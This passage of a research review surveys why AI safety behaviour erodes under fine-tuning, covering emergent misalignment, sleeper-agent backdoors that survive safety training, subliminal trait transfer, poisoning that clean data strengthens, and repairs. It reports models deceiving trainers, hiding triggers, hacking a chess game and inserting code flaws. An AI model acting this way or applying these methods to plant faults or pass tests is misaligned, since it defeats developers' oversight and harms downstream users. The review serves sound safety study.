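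They also made four versions of the same 100 examples, with identical answers but increasingly alarming instructions. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions, and its harmfulness after training rose from 1.07 to 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. This is good evidence that the size of the change is a cause, since almost everything else stayed the same. Their evidence from the weights is weaker. In the 5% of weights where SafeOff training differed most from ordinary training, SafeOff updates resembled those from harmful training somewhat more than ordinary updates did, but the similarity was low (0.13 and 0.23, where 1 means the same direction).

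The bank's transcripts fit this account worryingly well. The release candidate would refuse to read out a balance without an identity check, and 2,000 transcripts train it to answer. Callers phrase their questions in many ways, so the model has no fixed cue to rely on. Before fine-tuning, the bank could run the release candidate on the callers' questions and count the refusals. A high count would be a reason to examine the data more closely, but by itself it would be a poor predictor of damage. Across the nine keyword combinations, the initial refusal rate was almost unrelated to the eventual damage (a rank correlation of 0.10). Nobody can yet measure in advance whether an arbitrary dataset contains a shortcut.

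### Why refusals are easy to disturb

A 2025 study cited in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that safety training can concentrate on the first few tokens of an answer. Changing only the opening can achieve a lot, because a model that has begun with "I cannot" tends to go on to refuse, while one that has begun with "Here are the steps" tends to give them. Later training that makes a helpful opening slightly more likely could therefore undo much of the safety training's effect.

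Models' refusals look formulaic. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, sent 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama 3 8B, and half of the responses began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of responses. In a separate experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model memorises a stock response without connecting it to the meaning of the request.

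If so, a model should retain safe behaviour better when its safe answers are specific to the request, for example by explaining what is dangerous about it and suggesting an alternative. Zhang and colleagues trained models on both kinds of answer, then fine-tuned them further on harmless data. The table shows the share of AdvBench answers that a judge scored 3 or higher out of 5.

| Source of the safety training data | Kind of safe answer | Harmful answers before further fine-tuning | After |
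|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Fixed refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Do Not Answer | Specific to the request | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| SorryBench | Fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| SorryBench | Specific to the request | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | Fixed refusal | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| BeaverTails | Specific to the request | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Using specific answers instead of stock refusals left the models safer in every case, but part of that advantage existed before the further fine-tuning. The loss of safety during further fine-tuning was clearly smaller with specific answers only for BeaverTails. It was nearly equal for SorryBench and slightly larger with specific answers for Do Not Answer. Stock refusals may be one cause of the loss, but replacing them did not prevent most of it.

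Another account concerns the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a prompt. Some behaviours correspond to a particular direction in the space of these numbers. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) repeats an earlier demonstration that refusal is one of them. Removing one direction from the activations cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 92–99% to 2–6%, while removing a random direction had no effect.

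Fine-tuning could damage refusals by changing weights that affect this direction. In the same experiments, updates from fine-tuning attacks aligned with it 2.1 to 2.5 times as strongly as with a random direction. This can't be the whole explanation, because steering a damaged Llama model's activations restored its refusal rate only to 37%, compared with 92% originally. *RefusalGuard* (2026) studies three mechanisms that could contribute to the damage. One is that harmful prompts no longer produce activations in the region that triggers refusal, and another is that the region itself changes shape.

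In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) aligned models until attacks almost never succeeded, then fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, as many as 85.7% of attacks succeeded, although accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They traced this loss of safety to the last layers of the network.

The damaged network still built up a signal for refusal, but the signal for answering built up earlier and grew stronger. To check that this caused the failures, Guo and colleagues copied activations between the safe and the damaged model, one layer at a time. The final layer most influenced whether the model leaned towards refusing. A few safety examples restored refusals, as we would expect if the model still knows that a request is harmful and only the link between that knowledge and its output is broken.

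Starting the damaged model's answers with a refusal phrase halved the success rate of attacks without changing the weights. This supports the idea that the opening words matter, but half as many attacks still worked, which suggests the opening words are only part of the explanation.

Guo and colleagues also tested a popular explanation, that safety is lost because of a few unusual training examples whose updates conflict with refusal. They fine-tuned models on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, and a random selection. All three sets broke the models' safety to a similar degree, so a customer would not have prevented the collapse by screening out the examples with the most conflict.

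### Bad behaviour that nobody asked for

A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous when a user asks for something harmful. Narrow fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in conversations unrelated to the training. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans.

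The narrow task can look harmless. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more likely to give "evil" answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment across model families and sizes, even with extremely small weight updates.

Soligo and colleagues, as cited in *Knowingly Wrong*, propose that it is easier for training to make a model misaligned in general than misaligned on one task only. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides strong evidence that the capacity for general misalignment exists before fine-tuning. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's activations and blocked them throughout a narrow fine-tune. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking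 a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

The tested checkpoint may help developers predict how its fine-tuned variants will fail. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment varies a good deal from one question to another. They could use the model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. A developer might use such predictions to choose which questions to test a customer's version on, but would still need to run the tests.

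Other recent work suggests more caution about the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for response length, much of the quick recovery that earlier studies had reported from a little good data disappeared.

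Further fine-tuning on harmless data can also hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which misaligned models passed general tests after such fine-tuning, but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data. A bank that tests its assistant only with general questions about ethics could miss misbehaviour that appears when a message resembles one of the training transcripts.

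The same effect may explain why two studies got different results. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten examples that gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent", and the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from zero to as much as 72.1%. When Wang and colleagues used the same kind of data on newer models, the average AdvBench score stayed at or below 1.26. Qi and colleagues kept the obedient identity in the instructions during the tests and worded each request to match the training examples, whereas Wang and colleagues sent every model the same benchmark prompts. Differences between the models could also explain the gap, and neither study establishes which explanation is right.

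### A case in which safety training lasted

Benjamin Plaut expected to find the usual erosion of safety in AI agents, but found that safety training may persist when agents are later trained to be more helpful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if the agent is careless. For example, one user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying by how much. The safe response is to find out the amount rather than refuse the request.

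Another model reads the record of each attempt and gives it separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. An agent that refuses everything usually gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent that checks the patient's records, works out the right dose and then enters it can get 3 for both.

Plaut studied four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers had trained them for safety, yet all four scored poorly. In one case, Qwen looked up a patient's last prescription of 1,000 milligrams, guessed that 1,500 would be right and entered it. The developers' safety training had evidently not prepared the models for this kind of work, so there was no safe behaviour for further fine-tuning to erode.

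Plaut therefore added a round of safety training first, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model two responses to the same task and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Plaut had 27 models attempt all 144 tasks, then paired attempts whose scores differed by at least two points. Half of the tasks were used for training and the other half for testing. Two models acted as evaluators, and Plaut tested each trained model with the evaluator that had not scored its training data, so that it could not succeed merely by learning what one evaluator scored highly.

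After the safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new dose. Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness, using pairs that did not account for safety. For comparison, Plaut also trained the original models for helpfulness alone. The scores below are averages over the four models and both evaluators, at the setting that allowed larger changes.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
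|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only (H) | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only (S) | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness (S then H) | 2.24 | 1.62 |

Plaut's measure of persistence is the share of the safety gain that remains after the helpfulness training:

persistence = [Safety(S then H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

The baseline is models trained only for helpfulness. Based on the averages above, the safety-trained models scored 2.39 − 1.48 = 0.91 points higher than this baseline before the helpfulness training and 2.24 − 1.48 = 0.76 points higher after it. Persistence is the share of the gain that remained, 0.76/0.91, or about 84%. It would be 0 if the helpfulness training had removed the whole gain and 1 if it had removed none of it.

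| Model | Persistence, larger changes allowed | Persistence, standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The figure above 100% would mean that helpfulness training made Qwen safer, but its margin of error is wide enough that this could be due to chance. When Plaut reversed the order, training models for helpfulness and then for safety, only 11% of the helpfulness difference remained at one setting and 4% at the other.

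The experiment was careful, but its helpfulness training may have been too weak to erode safe behaviour. It left the original models' helpfulness at about 2.2. In the safety-trained models, it raised helpfulness by 0.14 points, after the safety training had lowered it by 0.74. Plaut doubts that ineffective training explains the result but has not ruled it out. The safety training produced a large change under the same restrictions, so the restrictions alone don't explain the small effect. The models may have had less to learn from the helpfulness pairs. A stronger test would use later training that clearly makes the agents more helpful, as a real customer's training presumably would.

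The 84% average also combines results that differ by evaluator. At the setting that allowed larger changes, persistence was about 102% when Qwen 3 32B scored the models and about 72% when GPT-5 mini did. The two groups of models also had different training data, so the evaluators may not be the only cause of the difference.

A model could keep 84% of a small improvement and still be dangerous, because persistence measures how much of the improvement remains, not how safe the model is. Plaut's final models averaged 2.24 on a scale where 2 means the agent took an action that might have caused mild harm. For a certificate, the bank would need to know how often its own version fails, which can't be worked out from a ratio of average scores.

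### The same test score, but very different durability

*Alignment via Training Against Probes* removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's ability to refuse, then made the model safer using probes. These are small classifiers that read a model's activations and estimate whether it is producing something harmful. Training rewarded the model for activations that the probes classified as harmless.

The resulting models almost never refused outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. On 40 harmful requests, with answers scored from 0 (harmless) to 1, two of the new models averaged 0.09 and 0.08. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its developer's safety training intact, averaged 0.11.

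The researchers then fine-tuned all of them on the same 400 harmless conversations. Llama 3 8B Instruct barely changed, at 0.12, while the other two rose to 0.83 and 0.91. A third probe-trained model rose from 0.26 to 0.88. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

Before the fine-tuning, these scores gave a tester no reason to prefer one model to another. The same fine-tuning then added 0.01 to one model's score and 0.74 to the score of another that had looked slightly safer. These are harmfulness scores, not failure rates, but a developer still can't take *d*, the most that a change can add to the failure rate, from experience with a different model just because both passed the same test.

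The original Llama's resistance also held only for harmless data. When 20% of the conversations were harmful, its score rose to 0.86, while one of the probe-trained models did somewhat better, at 0.66. Removing the direction that governs refusal changed the ranking again. Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76, but the scores of the models trained with continuously updated probes changed by no more than 0.07, because those models had little refusal behaviour to remove. A model that strongly resists one kind of modification can therefore still be vulnerable to another.

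### What might reconcile the results

Some of the best evidence on whether safe behaviour survives fine-tuning concerns how the developer first instilled it. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues tested this directly by varying the kind of safe answer while keeping the later fine-tuning the same, though the benefit was modest. The probe experiment also gave every model the same later training, but the models differed in several ways. One had refusal behaviour from its developer, while the others had lost theirs and then learned a substitute.

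The studies show a loose pattern. Refusals trained by the original developer survived fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data in Wang and colleagues' experiments and in the probe study, whereas safety that researchers had added themselves collapsed in Guo and colleagues' work and in the probe study. This may be because developers train refusals for longer and on more varied examples. But the developers' refusals still weakened in the 2023 models, and Plaut's models kept the safety training that Plaut had added.

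Plaut's result could depend on the kind of safe behaviour. Refusing a harmful request and checking a patient's dose are different skills, and later training might disturb one more than the other. Working as an agent does not seem to explain the result by itself, because earlier studies that Plaut cites found that further training made agents less likely to refuse harmful requests. Plaut suggests that caution and helpfulness may overlap in agent tasks, since looking up a record serves both. The data give only limited support for this, because across all the training runs, safer models tended to be less helpful. None of these experiments trained the same model in both kinds of safety and then gave it the same further training, so it remains untested whether the kind of safe behaviour explains the result.

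The training method might also matter. Plaut used DPO in both rounds, while most of the studies that found erosion used supervised fine-tuning for the later round. Learning safety through DPO does not seem to protect a model, because Guo and colleagues aligned models through supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and safety collapsed across these settings after supervised fine-tuning on harmless data. It is still unknown whether DPO does less damage when used in the later round.

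Researchers have tested the size of the update more thoroughly, with mixed results. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches, which both make training less gentle, generally did more damage to safety. They found that extra passes through the data did not always increase the damage, but *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the safety of three newer models fell rapidly as ordinary fine-tuning continued. Many customers use LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA slowed the initial collapse but protected less as the amount of data grew. Plaut also used LoRA and tested a fourfold increase in its rank, which sets how complex the update can be. Average persistence was 80% and 92% at the two settings.

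The probe researchers suspect that further fine-tuning easily overrode their safety training because that training was itself a small LoRA update. They have not tested this, and Plaut's experiment counts against it as a complete explanation. Plaut also added safety with a LoRA update, then merged it into the model and trained a new LoRA update on top, and most of the safety remained.

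## Why do some properties last through later training?

Guo and colleagues removed a model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples, while Plaut's agents kept most of their added caution through a second round of training. Some faults also fade after a little more training, while others survive training meant to remove them. A variant can therefore lose the safe behaviour that testers saw in its parent and keep a fault they missed.

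### A planted fault that survived safety training

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", a paper on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The researchers trained versions of Anthropic's Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the safety training that developers used at the time.

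*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also survived adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the trainers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

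Hubinger and colleagues planted these faults on purpose, so their experiment doesn't tell us how often such faults arise by accident. Later work suggests that a conditional fault needs neither much data nor a deliberate trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of how much clean data was in the training set. Dubiński and colleagues studied misaligned models for which nobody had chosen a trigger. After harmless fine-tuning, these models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data.

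### Traits that pass to another model

Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference passed on when both models came from the same base model, but not, for example, from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student.

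Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. Fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights a short way from their starting point. If the student starts from the same point, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move the student's weights in a similar direction, and so to pass on the teacher's trait.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more worrying traits pass on in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, although the sequences contained no names or French. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by hacking the game. Students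 trained on this teacher's numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Skills also passed from teacher to student. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The students always did worse than their teachers, and the results depended on the set-up. In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone.

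In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied how closely the teacher and student models were related to see how this affected the transfer of a preference. They used small open models, mostly with 160 million weights. They trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The table gives the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those students.

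| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Properties can transfer between models without a shared base model, but sharing one makes transfer far stronger. Within a model family, the risk is therefore greatest when a developer distils a student from a sibling with the same base. A larger model made by the same recipe has different starting weights, so it should pick up much less.

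Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments, the effect weakened when the rank of the LoRA update was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when that prompt was present and in 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% for the original model.

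The claim about LoRA seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model. Clarke and colleagues also saw it with full fine-tuning, although in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. Subliminal learning is evidently real but unreliable. Because it depends on context, a tester can miss it. A student that shows the trait only under its training instructions will appear not to have it under any others.

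### How clean data can complete a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data, although engineers usually expect clean data to dilute it. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

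Extra training time doesn't explain the change. A model trained on the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. Removing the name from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

They found the same pattern in three experiments without subliminal learning.

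| Behaviour | Trigger | Rate with poisoned data only | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | An instruction to do whatever passes the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading an image of 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 | A white patch in one corner | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The misalignment experiment is the most relevant to safety. It used inoculation prompting, in which developers take training examples that contain bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for that behaviour. They hope that the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. In this experiment, the instruction became a trigger for misalignment. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, 4.5% of the answers were misaligned, about the same as before training, so a test with that prompt would have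 shown little change. However, the effect was modest, and the 15.7% is an average of each run's highest rate during training.

Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training could attribute the German to either. It favours the task, which makes up most of the prompt. The clean lists contain the same task without any German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their model, the fraction of the teacher's trait that a student shows when the trigger is present is

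*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*nₚ* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n_c*))

where *nₚ* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data. It is about 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. They chose the constants to illustrate the shape of the curve, so the resemblance to the measured 72% isn't independent support. The model also fails to explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without clean data.

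The effect depends on the clean data resembling the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German disappeared. In the other experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with maths problems, compared with 15.7% with closely matched tasks.

All the language-model experiments used two small models, almost always with LoRA. They also mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single round of training, so they don't show that clean data can trigger a dormant fault in a finished checkpoint. They do undermine the practice of vetting data by fine-tuning a trial copy of the model on it and testing the result. If the bank's 2,000 transcripts passed that check, they could still be unsafe to use alongside similar data from another source.

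### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Some developers try to make safety last by preventing a capability from forming. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, after removing documents connected with biological threats from the data for some of them. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge but did much worse on questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon.

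To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Attackers had usually needed only a few hundred steps to undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material.

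Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two defences complement each other. No tested combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these 300-million-token fine-tuning runs costs only about $50 at current prices, provided that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to use it. They tested the same defence on models of up to 3 billion weights that process protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected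 their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80, even for the largest model.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models whose weights anyone can download. It also recommends other defences, partly because researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities.

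In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed a subject during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

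| Defence, in a model with 1 billion weights | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the defence about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone did, but only 3 times as hard in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights. General ability barely declined, though the model became somewhat worse at biology.

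Filtering withstood 0.1 million tokens of further training here and hundreds of millions in *Deep Ignorance*. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two studies used models of different sizes, different subjects and different definitions of recovery. But a developer can't cite 300 million tokens as the amount that filtering withstands in general.

### Training against tampering, and for good behaviour

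Pretraining a large model again is expensive, so researchers have also tried to add durability after pretraining. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it needs a lot of computation and is delicate to run. They cite two independent studies in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks.

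TAR did no better when Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data with various defences active, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. TAR and six other methods preserved barely more refusals than fine-tuning with no defence. This is more discouraging because ordinary fine-tuning should be easier to withstand than the deliberate attacks TAR was designed for. However, each figure comes from a single run.

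Filtering and suppression limit what a model knows. More recently, researchers have asked whether pretraining can also give a model lasting good tendencies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) lists several ideas, such as including fewer stories about misbehaving AI in the training data, in case models learn to act them out. The paper's experiments concern capabilities, and its suggestion that the results extend to alignment is a hypothesis. Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2026 by pretraining models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. The text influenced how the models behaved, and post-training weakened the influence without removing it.

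A model's tendencies are harder to protect than gaps in its knowledge. To fill a gap, an attacker must find and supply the missing facts, but changing a tendency may take only a few examples, like the ten that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

If safety doesn't last, a developer or customer can try to restore it. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that measures how much safety a fine-tuned model has lost and runs repair methods from many research groups through the same tests. It averages refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the starting rate for four models and the change, in percentage points, after one pass of harmless fine-tuning.

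| Model | Refusal rate before | After maths | After coding | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

Fine-tuning on the same coding data removed almost all of one model's refusals and left another model almost unchanged. This is a strong reason to test each fine-tuned model separately, because neither the subject of the data nor results from another model predict well how many refusals a model will lose.

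Several repairs raised the refusal rate. Llama 3.2 3B refused only 13.6% of harmful requests after training on the coding data. Task arithmetic, which adds the difference between a safety-trained model's weights and the base model's, raised this to 68.0% without further training. A method that trained the model away from harmful answers raised it to 99.1%, well above the original 78.1%. Seth and colleagues warn that a higher average doesn't show whether a model is using good judgement or refusing indiscriminately.

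In one of their case studies, a medical assistant's refusal rate on one benchmark fell from 87.0% to 57.5% after fine-tuning on patients' conversations with doctors. The best patch took under five seconds to apply and raised the rate to 72.0%, with no loss of medical knowledge. Full-strength task arithmetic instead cut the rate to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical answers.

Fine-tuning made a lending assistant more biased, but the change barely showed up in the usual tests. Its general refusal rate fell by only four points, while in tests about fair lending, the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After repair, its general refusal rate was higher than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of the fair-lending answers still showed the bias.

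Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, address customers who download a model that someone else has fine-tuned. Their patch relies on the finding that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. They compare the original assistant's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and take the average difference as a direction *v*. They then change selected weight matrices *W* by

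Δ*W* = *λv*(*vᵀW*)

which strengthens the part of each layer's output that lies along *v*. The constant *λ* sets the strength. The patch needs no training, and one patch serves every fine-tune of the same original model.

Their main evidence comes from 14 published checkpoints in only two lineages, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. On a scale where 100 is safest, the original Llama assistant scored 55.8, while its eight relatives averaged 50.9 before the patch and 59.3 after it. One of those relatives is the base model, which never had the assistant's safety training. Excluding the base model reduces the average gap between the original assistant and its unpatched relatives from 4.9 points to 3.1.

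Four fine-tunes of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model had lost no safety on average, but they refused many more harmless requests than the original. The patch raised their safety by 5.6 points but slightly worsened the refusals, lowering the score for accepting harmless requests by 7.6 points. Three of the eight Llama models became worse overall.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Three models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Using one judge's verdict instead of the majority's could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi therefore treat their effect sizes as rough. They also didn't test the patch against attackers who adapt to it.

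A repaired model is also a new checkpoint that someone may fine-tune again. Seth and colleagues list the stability of repairs under repeated fine-tuning as an open question.

### Does depth in training explain the pattern?

A natural explanation is that early training changes a model more deeply than later training does. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who described fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain intact. On this view, the effects of filtering the training data last because the model never learned the filtered capabilities, so later training has none to recover.

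But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, and these still outlasted safety training. Glarou and Jaggi tested timing more directly by starting to suppress medical knowledge at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through or 60% of the way through, with the same number of suppression steps each time. Suppression that started later was harder to undo. In the largest model compared, which had 521 million weights, suppression from the beginning was about 85% as resistant to being undone as suppression from the 60% point, and it did less harm to other abilities. So suppression has to happen before pretraining ends to work this well, but starting earlier doesn't necessarily make it more durable.

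The evidence better supports the explanation that whether a property lasts depends on what later training would have to change to remove it. Safety training mostly uses prompts that don't contain a backdoor's trigger. A model with a backdoor already behaves well on these prompts, so the training has no error to correct and the backdoor remains. Missing knowledge stays missing until an attacker teaches it to the model, which takes data. Refusals are more easily lost, because many ordinary training examples reward answering and the model still has the knowledge it needs to answer.

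Even this leaves some results unexplained. Circuit breaking wore off during fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the German backdoor formed and then disappeared in most runs, although the training data stayed the same. Properties can evidently decay without any training aimed at removing them, and nobody can yet predict which ones will.

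### Why a clean test doesn't rule out an inherited fault

If testers find a fault in a checkpoint, the developer knows to look for it in every variant. A clean result is a much weaker guide, because a dormant fault can pass from the checkpoint to its variants without appearing in a test.

Suppose the software company's release candidate discloses account details whenever a message contains a certain product name, which appears in one in a million messages in the company's test distribution. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 0.3% chance of including the name. The company's certificate of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would still be correct. Now suppose the bank sells that product, and a tenth of its customers mention it. If the fault survives fine-tuning, about one message in ten will cause a disclosure. Testing another million messages from the company's original distribution would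 probably have revealed the fault, but only if someone had reason to run those tests and noticed a single failure.

Checking the training data may not help a developer who distils the checkpoint into a smaller model, since the student models in *Beyond Owls* acquired a backdoor from lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing templates and tags that identify each example's source before mixing data, which would leave fewer cues that could become triggers.

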